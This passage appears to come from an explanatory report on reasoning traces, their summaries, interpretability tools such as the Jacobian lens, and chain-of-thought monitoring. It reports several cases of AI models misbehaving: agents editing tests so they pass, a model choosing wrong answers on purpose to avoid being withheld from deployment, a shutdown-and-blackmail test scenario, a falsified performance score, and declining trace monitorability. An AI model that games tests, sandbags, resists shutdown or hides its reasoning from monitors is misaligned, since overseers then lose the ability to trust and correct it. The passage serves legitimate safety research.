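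| Key steps disappear, or wrong ones appear | The working itself | Probably observed in a minority of *R3*'s summaries |
| The answer moves to after its derivation | A clue that the derivation may not have mattered | Possible, but untested |
| Hedges disappear | Signs of doubt | A warning from Li and colleagues, untested |
| Odd wording becomes ordinary | Signs of drift in training or a faulty server | Likely, but untested |
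| The steps seem to fit together better | Gaps and jumps in the argument | A warning from Li and colleagues, untested |

Few studies directly compare readers of raw traces with readers of summaries. The closest is the experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which people judged whether R1's answers to exam problems were right. Their acceptance rates imply that people who saw the raw trace judged 60.5% of answers correctly, and people who saw a summary 57.5%. With about 200 judgements in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also judged whether an answer was right, whereas a monitor often needs to know how the model reached it.

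A better test would use an open-weight model's traces from cases where a hint is known to have changed the answer. Researchers could summarise these traces as a provider would and give the same monitor both the originals and the summaries.

### The unit-distance proof

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. He conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart can't grow much faster than n. The model showed that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

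OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is a 125-page first-person text that accompanied the proof. Its abstract describes it as a "rewritten summary", while OpenAI's announcement describes it as an "abridged version" of the chain of thought. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called it simply the chain of thought, and told Quanta Magazine's reporter to "just go and look at it".

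The text keeps a lot for a summary. An early passage adds up d arrows of length 1 in every possible combination, which gives 2^d points and d × 2^(d−1) pairs at distance 1, or about ½ n log₂ n pairs for n points. The text describes this idea as "cute, but much weaker" than Erdős's own construction. Other attempts fail in similar ways, and one passage includes the line "I am not sure in that generality". So a summary can preserve both dead ends and doubts. But without the raw trace, outsiders can't tell how many more the rewriting removed, or whether the attempts originally came in this order.

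That uncertainty affects what mathematicians can learn from the text. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, quote it as the model's chain of thought. They pick out a passage about number fields (number systems that extend the ordinary fractions), which turned out to be the key to the proof. The passage notes that describing a set of points algebraically may require a number field of enormous degree, and suggests that this is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

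This sentence may not mark the moment when the model had its idea, because the rewritten text tries several constructions from number fields about three pages earlier. The sentence turns an obstacle into an opportunity, which makes it a good link between two passages, and someone rewriting a long and messy text might have added it for that reason. It may equally be the model's own, but we would need the raw trace to find out.

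Another inference by Alon and colleagues is easier to check. The proof builds an infinite tower of number fields, in which each field's degree over the first is a power of a chosen prime. The model used 3, although they found the notation a bit simpler with 2. They say the reason for the choice is unclear, but point to a line in the rewritten text about "nuisances" that arise with 2. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the paper setting out the proof, reproduces the model's final response word for word. According to that response, choosing 3 "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues" ("dyadic" refers to the prime 2).

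The rewritten text therefore agrees with something the model certainly wrote, so for this one claim readers don't have to rely on the people who rewrote the trace. They still can't be sure that the stated reason led the model to choose 3, because that concerns the first gap.

Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI didn't release the model's original output. This is true of the trace, but OpenAI did publish the final response and the prompt, which an AI system had written. The article also quotes the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, who complains more broadly that announcements like this one withhold basic information needed to assess a result's scientific meaning. His complaint still applies, since OpenAI released neither the raw trace nor the training data.

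None of this casts doubt on the proof, which outside mathematicians have checked. But the human-sounding prose is weak evidence for Bubeck's view of how the model reasons, because others rewrote it. The sequence of attempts and failures is better evidence, if the rewriting left it intact.

### A short trace and its summary

An invented example makes it easier to see what a summary can hide. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and mentions that her teacher got 21. The model writes this trace:

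> Teacher got 21, so probably 21. Check. 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. 1071 = 9 × 119, and 119 looks prime, so the only common factor is 3. Doesn't match. Euclid instead. 1071 − 2 × 462 = 157, no, 147. 462 − 3 × 147 = 21. 147 = 7 × 21. Good, vantage 21.

The summariser turns it into this:

> I used the Euclidean algorithm. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly. The greatest common divisor is therefore 21.

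Every sentence in the summary accurately describes the trace or the numbers. The table shows what a reader could reasonably infer from each text.

| Inference | From the trace | From the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 21 is the right answer | Yes, by checking the divisions | Yes, in the same way |
| The model wrote out the divisions | Yes | Probably, unless the summariser supplied them |
| The model wrote 21 before working it out | Yes | No, and the summary suggests the opposite |
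| The teacher's answer made the model change its method | Likely, and worth testing | No sign of it |
| The model made mistakes on the way | Yes, two | No sign of them |
| The model writes clear, orderly prose | No | Seemingly yes, but wrongly |
| The divisions produced the answer | Not without an experiment | Not without an experiment |

The first mistake was to take 119 for a prime, when it is 7 × 17. The model abandoned that method because the result disagreed with the teacher. This did no harm here because the teacher was right. If the teacher had said 3, the same habit might have led the model to accept its faulty factorisation and stop. Someone reading the trace could spot this risk and test it by changing the teacher's answer, but someone reading only the summary would have no reason to think of it.

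Both readers can still check the arithmetic equally well, and the summary is easier to follow. A user who only wants to know whether the answer is 21 loses nothing by reading the summary instead.

### When a summary is the better text

Many readers will learn more from a summary than from the raw trace. An ideal monitor could never do worse with the raw trace, because it could always summarise the trace itself. But *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* distinguishes ideal monitors from practical ones, which have limited capacity and can miss information. A person with ten minutes to read a 30,000-token trace might well miss a single suspicious line that a good summariser would have put at the top.

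Which text is most useful also depends on what the reader wants to know. A mathematician who wants to understand the unit-distance proof should start with the few pages in which Alon and colleagues prove the result. They simplified and partly generalised the model's argument, so their version is even further from its computation than the 125-page text. A historian of the discovery, or a safety researcher who suspects that the model took a shortcut, needs a text closer to the computation.

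It can be reasonable to give users summaries, as long as the developer keeps the raw traces and lets someone with no stake in the result examine them. The developer could also test its own summariser without revealing any traces. It could plant hints in a few thousand prompts, find the traces that mention a hint, and publish the percentage whose summaries mention it too.

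## Reading the model's internal states instead of its text

When a trace is blank, garbled or suspiciously tidy, anyone who has the model's weights can examine its activations instead, because the network computes them whatever the trace contains. But activations are lists of thousands of unlabelled numbers that someone has to interpret.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

The simplest tool is a probe, a calculation that estimates from the activations whether the model is representing a particular thing. Li, Damianou and colleagues used one in their experiment on playlist requests. They had another model write 7,730 pairs of requests, one safe and one unsafe, in similar wording. They then compared the average activations for the two kinds:

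```
v    =  average(unsafe requests)  −  average(safe requests)
α_s  =  cosine( h_s , v )
```

Here v is a direction in the space of possible activations, and h_s is the average activation over the tokens in step s of a trace. The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely h_s points along v. It can rise at a step whose words don't mention safety, so a probe can provide information that the trace's text doesn't.

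However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a probe detects the remainder 147 while a model looks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model may have computed 147 but found the answer, 21, without using it, by factorising both numbers.

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers strengthen, remove or replace a direction in its activations, then let it continue. Brauer and colleagues did this by swapping the activations at the dots in one question with those in another. The reasoning is the same as for editing a remainder in a written trace.

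In circuit tracing, researchers try to map the model's whole computation from question to answer. They train a second network to break the activations into features, recurring patterns that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. A person or another model has to label each feature, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

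### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 without writing any working. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out that it ended in 5, because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

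When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare this to the many situations in which people give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes.

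Claude gave its description on request, after it had answered, like the shopper explaining her choice of stockings. It had learned from many people's explanations of addition, so it was likely to write the schoolbook method. Because this description wasn't a reasoning trace, we can't conclude from it that traces are fictitious too, or infer what happens when a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answers. A model may well need those lines to add two 30-digit numbers.

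Circuit tracing has gaps too. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Finding words that the model hasn't written

In July 2026, the same group at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that starts from words instead of circuits. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later.

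The idea of a workspace comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A piece of information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether language models have developed anything that works similarly.

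Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. In the notation for a forward pass, where h(t, k) stands for the activations at position t after layer k, and L is the number of layers, it works like this:

```
J_k      =  average of  ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, k)    over t′ ≥ t and 1,000 texts
lens(h)  =  softmax( W · norm( J_k · h ) )
```

The derivative measures how much a small change to the activations after layer k would change those at the top layer, at the same position and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many texts because an activation may push the model towards a word for reasons specific to one text. Norm rescales the numbers, and the matrix W then turns them into one score per token. The result is a ranked list of the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

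The lens also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the activations that are combinations of a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of its layers, the lens produced noise. In the last few, it mostly listed the token the model was about to write. In between, it often listed words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, Claude wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". When Claude Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order.

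### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether Claude uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues asked it for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, though not in the prompt or the answer. When they swapped the strengths of the activations along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything else unchanged, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

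Across 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect at layers about 17% earlier than exchanging the answers did. This suggests that the exchange doesn't work just because the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8", since both exchanges should then work at the same layers.

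Another worry is that the lens picks out directions because they influence what the model says, so changing them would naturally change what it says. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built representations of concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts, and split each into a part inside the J-space and the remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part worked in two tests. In the first, Claude had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In the second, it had to answer a two-step question.

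| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the five likeliest names | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the first test and about 10–15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. This is the study's best evidence that the J-space's importance doesn't just come from how the lens defines it.

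Claude could also use one representation to answer different kinds of questions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped its representation of "France" for that of "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to questions about France. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

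### Present but unused, used but absent

The clearest evidence that decoding isn't enough comes from eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. When the passage was in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever task Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
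| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

A researcher who had only decoded "Spanish" from Claude's internal states while it continued the passage might have concluded that this representation caused it to write in Spanish. The exchange shows that Claude was relying on some other representation of the language.

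The model can also have information that doesn't appear in the lens. Claude can continue a passage whose lines are all about the same length and break its own lines in about the right place, so it must keep some track of line length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens as it wrote, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

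Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space in general, by removing the ten strongest word directions at each position. Claude's scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments hardly changed, but the heaviest suppression reduced its accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. They describe this as a difference between automatic and flexible processing, but say they can't predict which kind a new task will need.

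### Suspecting a test

The study also applied the lens to a scenario in which Claude manages a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, before Claude had written anything.

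Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for about 30 such words. Claude called the scenario a test in its reasoning in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. Its suspicion was therefore only one cause of its good behaviour. The words included "testing" and "experiment", whose directions may have other functions in the network, so the 13 attempts may not be due to lost suspicion alone.

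Here the trace and the activations largely matched. The lens would be more useful where the trace left something out, but then nobody could check the lens's reading against the text.

### What the study claims, and what critics accept

Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report, adjust on request and reason with, while most of its processing works differently. They don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's workspace, which depends on signals looping between regions, and they take no position on whether the model feels anything. They also don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch misbehaviour, since a harmful behaviour might become automatic with practice and no longer pass through it.

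One of their experiments may bear less on that last question than it seems to. Suppressing the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical, but it did the same to Claude's descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space seems to support a way of writing about experience, whoever is supposed to be having it.

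Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment before publication, which is useful but is not independent review. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, call the finding a landmark. In their view, information becomes conscious when it enters a global workspace, and there is nothing further to explain. But they list large differences between Claude and people, including that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. They also wanted better evidence that information enters the J-space all at once, as it seems to enter awareness in people. Gurnee and colleagues responded with an experiment that blended the input for two country names. The early layers reflected the mixture, while the later ones reflected only one country or the other.

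In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they think the evidence for it is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, in which what is already there affects what enters next. The strongest is that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory. They aren't convinced of either stronger claim. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on later text, so these directions might influence much of the network without having anything else in common. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues are highly uncertain whether Claude has experiences.

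Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for his commentary. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### How far to trust a reading

Different tools can give different readings of the same activations. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with an older method, the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output from its middle layers. On a question about the colour of a planet, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way up the network. Someone with only the tuned lens might think the model settled on its answer early and never worked through the steps. Removing the J-lens's directions disturbed the answers to questions like this about twice as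 much as removing the tuned lens's directions, which supports the J-lens's reading.

Even so, the J-lens captures only part of what happens in the model. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The lens has no single entry for an idea that takes more than one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some readings make no sense to anyone. The noise in the first third of the network could mean that those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read them.

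Researchers also decide what the readings mean. Li, Damianou and colleagues call v a safety direction because they sorted the requests into safe and unsafe. If the unsafe requests also used blunter words, v will partly measure bluntness. The J-lens takes its labels from the model's vocabulary, so researchers have less to decide, but they still have to interpret the words. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, the lens showed "realistic", and Gurnee and colleagues thought this probably reflected an intention to make the fake data plausible. It might instead have reflected an assessment of the score the system could realistically reach.

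### Are these better candidates for thoughts?

If a thought is a state whose content guides behaviour, the representation of the spider is a very good candidate. Replacing it with the representation of an ant changes the answer from 8 to 6, which is correct for ants. This is the same kind of evidence as editing a written remainder and seeing the answer change from 21 to 3. The spider representation also passes McDermott's test, because the swap would have the same effect if we called the two patterns G0034 and G0035.

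The evidence is weaker for some of the more colourful claims. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that Claude seems to notice when it fails to suppress a thought. When researchers told Claude not to think about something, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the model before it was trained as an assistant. The paper it summarises is more cautious, because the word may be a response to the instruction rather than to any failure.

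Written traces still have the clear advantage of containing sentences. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" in it doesn't show how the three are related. Chalmers illustrates this problem with "kill" and "humans". By the time Claude had finished reading the emails about the executive, the lens was listing "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but Claude never attempted blackmail without the intervention. The words could have been part of a plan, a plan that Claude rejected, or a recognition of what someone else might do. A trace containing the sentence "I could threaten him, but that would be wrong" distinguishes these possibilities, provided that the trace is faithful. Fodor would also want evidence that the model combines its concepts by rules, which a list of active words can't provide.

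Activations can provide better evidence of what caused an answer, while a trace can express more exactly what the model was representing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may be one way a model computes with its workspace. On this view, a remainder represented internally and a remainder written in the trace are stages of the same calculation, much as Clark and Chalmers treat the digits written down in long multiplication.

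Their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fit this suggestion. Suppressing the J-space did much less harm when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They take this to mean that the written steps held information the J-space would otherwise have needed to hold. Part of the difference may come from the experiment's design, though, because they never removed any of the ten words most likely to come next. When a model is about to write an intermediate result, that result is usually one of those ten, so it would not have been removed.

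### Reasoning in vectors

A written token carries very little information back to the bottom layer, but a network can be built to pass back much more. Researchers at Meta described one such design, Coconut, in late 2024. It feeds the whole list of numbers from the top layer back in as the next input, instead of using them to choose a token. The model can reason this way for several steps before it returns to words.

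The researchers tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On GSM8K, it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for no reasoning. On a logic task that requires searching many possible routes, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues trained a larger model, with 3.5 billion parameters, that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each token. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with the number of repetitions. The abstract tokens in *Thinking Without Words* (2026) are closer to ordinary text, because the model still has to choose each one from a fixed list.

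With designs like Coconut, a reader would have no text to check for that part of the reasoning, so tools for reading activations would matter more. The Meta researchers tried one on a problem about someone who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. When they converted Coconut's first vector into words, the likely tokens included both 180 and 9. These are the results of two possible first steps towards the answer of 540 metres, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. A written trace would normally have had to start with one or the other.

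## What a monitor can and cannot infer from a trace

Examining activations takes a lot of work for each question. A developer may have thousands of agents (models that act by calling tools, such as a code editor or a web browser) running at once, and can't study each run this way. Developers such as OpenAI therefore have another model read what the agents write and flag anything that looks wrong. That model, or a person doing the same job, is called a monitor. A monitor only has to detect whether an agent did a particular thing, such as cheating on a test, and doesn't need to explain how the agent reached its answer.

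### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor and the property as well as on the text. In their example, an agent that writes a faithful account in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French, even if the account contains all the information needed for the prediction.

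Suppose an agent is told to fix a program so that it passes its tests, but edits the tests instead. The invented traces below show how monitorability can differ from faithfulness and legibility.

| What the trace contains | Faithful? | Legible? | Can the monitor detect the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't fix this bug, so I'll change the test." | Yes, if that was the reason | Yes | Yes |
| "The test is out of date, so I'll correct it", as an excuse | No | Yes | Yes |
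| "bug hard hard. test edit, pass, ok" | Perhaps | Barely | Yes |
| An accurate account of the attempted repair, with no mention of the tests | As far as it goes | Yes | No |

Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor usually doesn't need a faithful trace, and the second row supports this. The agent gives a false reason for editing the test, but the monitor can still detect the edit. Faithfulness matters more when the monitor is looking for a motive, because the same edit could come from an honest mistake about the test or a deliberate attempt to cheat.

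### A jury that accepted wrong analyses

If monitorability and faithfulness are different properties, evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two case studies. In the first, they gave DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, 200 tasks in which it had to determine whether a piece of code had a security flaw, what kind of flaw it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it.

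Li and colleagues first checked whether the written analysis matched the model's internal states. They used probes on the model's activations to detect whether a trace included steps such as identifying a flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the activations were recorded while the model reread its own trace, so the probes may only have detected what it was reading. Classifiers given only the text did about as well.

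Li and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. When they held the activations constant along the direction for identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, and the flaw-identifying step disappeared from 13 of the 27 traces that had contained it. Doing the same along each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. So the model's verdict probably depends partly on the state that the step describes. The evidence isn't strong, though, because the most disruptive random direction changed only four fewer verdicts. Li and colleagues claim only that the result is relevant to faithfulness.

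Li and colleagues then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human grade 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. The jury also fell short of this baseline when grading two larger models. Across all three models being graded, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When told to demand evidence from the code for each condition, it graded almost nothing as correct.

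In one case, DeepSeek-14B generated an argument that a program set aside too little memory for two copies of a string. In the C programming language, a null character marks the end of a string. According to this argument, null characters inside the string would make the length function count too few characters, so the copies would overflow. But the copying functions stop at the same null character, so they never copy the uncounted characters. The jury accepted the argument, but two human reviewers rejected it.

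The traces don't seem to have caused the jury's failure. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the jury scored about 0.15.

But this jury had an unusually hard job because it had to check technical reasoning. Many monitors instead look for signs of misconduct, such as a sentence in which an agent plans to cheat. The result is a good reason to doubt monitors that look for mistakes, but it is less relevant to those that look for misconduct.

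### A monitor that didn't need the trace

In their second case study, Li and colleagues took 398 exam questions and added to each a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose that option 112 times. In 48 of those cases it had answered the original question correctly, so the hint plausibly changed its answer.

GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor. It received the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer for 22 cases, and correctly identified the half in which the hint had changed the answer. However, the final answer was the hinted one in all of those cases and the correct one in all the others. Comparing the final answer with the correct one would have been enough to sort all 22 cases, so the test doesn't show that the trace helped.

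Nor does the monitor's success show that the traces were faithful. The model mentioned the expert in 73% of the selected traces, but it could mention him without describing how the hint had influenced it. To find where the hint had its effect, Li and colleagues copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how far this restored the original preference:

```
R  =  ( m_patched − m_hinted ) / ( m_clean − m_hinted )
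```

Here m is the correct option's score minus the hinted option's. If m is 3 without the hint, −1 with it, and 1 after the copying, R is 2/4, so the copying undid half of the hint's effect. Li and colleagues ran seven such tests. One scan seemed to find a promising place in the network, but stricter tests did not confirm it. The effect may be spread across the network, or their methods may have been too crude to locate it.

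Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list the links the claim depends on (from model to trace, from trace to answer, and from text to monitor) and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. They give the example of a university that uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor. Their evidence would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by a false authority, in cases like those tested, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer. Even the justified use is narrow, because the monitor was given the correct answers.

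They accept that newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, will probably make better monitors. But once a monitor may be better than human experts, its agreement with them no longer shows that it is right. Someone would need to check its judgements another way, for example by running the attack a trace describes.

### Scoring a monitor

Comparing monitors is harder than it looks, because models misbehave at different rates. If an agent cheats in 2% of its runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time and useless. Guan and colleagues therefore use a score called g-mean²:

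```
g-mean²  =  TPR × TNR
```

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest runs that it does not flag.

| Monitor | TPR | TNR | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good but imperfect | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

They rejected F1, a common score that combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct. A monitor whose TPR and TNR are both 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99 if half of all runs involve cheating, but only about 0.66 if 1% do. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases, so a change in g-mean² reflects how well the monitor works, not how often the model cheats.

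Because g-mean² does not depend on how common cheating is, it cannot show what share of alarms are false. If 1% of runs involve cheating, half of that monitor's alarms are false, even though its g-mean² is 0.98. The score also gives missed cheats and false alarms equal weight. A monitor with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 also gets 0.72, but it misses one cheat in ten, compared with one in five for the monitor in the table.

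### Comparing traces with actions

To score a monitor, researchers have to know what the agent really did. Guan and colleagues built their tests around three ways of finding out:

- **Intervention:** They change something in the prompt, measure whether the agent's behaviour changes, and check whether the monitor can find the reason. In one test, they tell the agent that it won't go into service if it turns out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. One trace then includes the line "So choose C to be wrong."
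- **Process:** They set a problem that has only a few routes to the right answer, such as one that needs a particular theorem. If the agent gets the answer right, the monitor should be able to find one of those routes in the trace.
- **Outcome property:** They set up a task whose result gives the agent away. If a coding task is impossible but the program passes all its tests, the agent must have subverted them.

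An intervention can't always show what happened in a single run. If an agent gives a wrong answer about cybersecurity and its trace contains nothing suspicious, it may be hiding what it knows or may have made a mistake. Guan and colleagues therefore estimate how often each happens by comparing many runs with and without the intervention.

GPT-5 Thinking served as the monitor in a comparison of three sources of evidence: the trace alone, the actions alone (tool calls, their results and the final answer), and both together. The monitor did much better with only the trace than with only the actions, and better still with both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a shorter account of the same work, also reports that monitoring actions and outputs alone performs far worse than monitoring the trace.

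This is good practical evidence that traces contain information about behaviour that the actions don't reveal. But the gap may depend on the tests. Some of them are exam questions, where an agent may do little more than choose a letter. An agent that spends an hour changing files leaves much more for a monitor to examine, even without a trace.

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. In some cases, OpenAI could replace a model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned at length, performed similarly and was easier to monitor. This takes more computation overall, which Guan and colleagues call a monitorability tax. They could also help the monitor by asking the agent follow-up questions and sharing the trace the agent wrote while answering. A follow-up answer may be a rationalisation made up afterwards, but it only has to help the monitor predict what the agent did.

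They also checked that the tests could detect a decline. When they deliberately applied training pressure to the content of models' traces, the scores fell. The scores should also fall if strange or garbled wording hides something the monitor needs, so researchers don't have to decide separately how serious an odd word is. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code, so outsiders can repeat the work on models whose traces they can read.

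### An opportunity that could disappear

Korbak and colleagues made the general case for monitoring in July 2025. When a model reasons in human language, a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave as well as the misbehaviour itself. On long enough tasks, some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. But they also say that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, and recommend using it alongside other methods.

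They call it fragile because it depends partly on how developers build and train their models, and because models write down much of their reasoning without needing to. Guan and colleagues list several ways monitorability could decline. Developers may reward shorter traces, which encourages models to compress them. Some stage of training may unintentionally shape what traces contain. Larger models may rely less on the text, and new model designs may not use it at all.

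The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar position. It recommends that developers publish standard monitorability evaluations and warns that highly advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators covering how natural and faithful traces are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the trace improves detection. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

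### Can models control what they write?

Monitoring would be much less useful if a model could reshape its trace when it knew someone was reading. OpenAI can't easily recreate every incentive a model might have to do this, so it measures CoT controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about its trace, such as writing only in lowercase letters, while working on a problem.

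In March 2026, models were bad at controlling their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an existing test problem with an instruction about the chain of thought. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally understood the instruction, and they often wrote in the trace that they were failing to follow it but continued to fail.

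Larger open models had somewhat more control. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly, but reasoning for longer lowered scores. This may be partly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. If a model obeys the instruction in 99% of its sentences, and slips occur independently, it has about a 60% chance of completing 50 sentences without a slip and less than a 1% chance of completing 500.

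*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a post about the same research, adds that models controlled their traces slightly better on easy tasks. This is likely because a model can solve an easy problem without the trace, so changing the text does not hurt its performance.

OpenAI took the low scores as good news for monitoring, but acknowledged it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay that way. It planned to report controllability with each new frontier model, as an early warning.

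### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

The warning came within six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives results from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra for three of the company's models, on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | How often it controlled its trace as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Because all three figures are for traces of similar length, shorter traces can't explain much of the rise.

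Controllability is only a proxy for monitorability, but direct measures of monitorability declined too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers monitorability in ordinary and adversarial conditions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding of a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models, and adds that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model was also less likely to include incriminating information in its trace.

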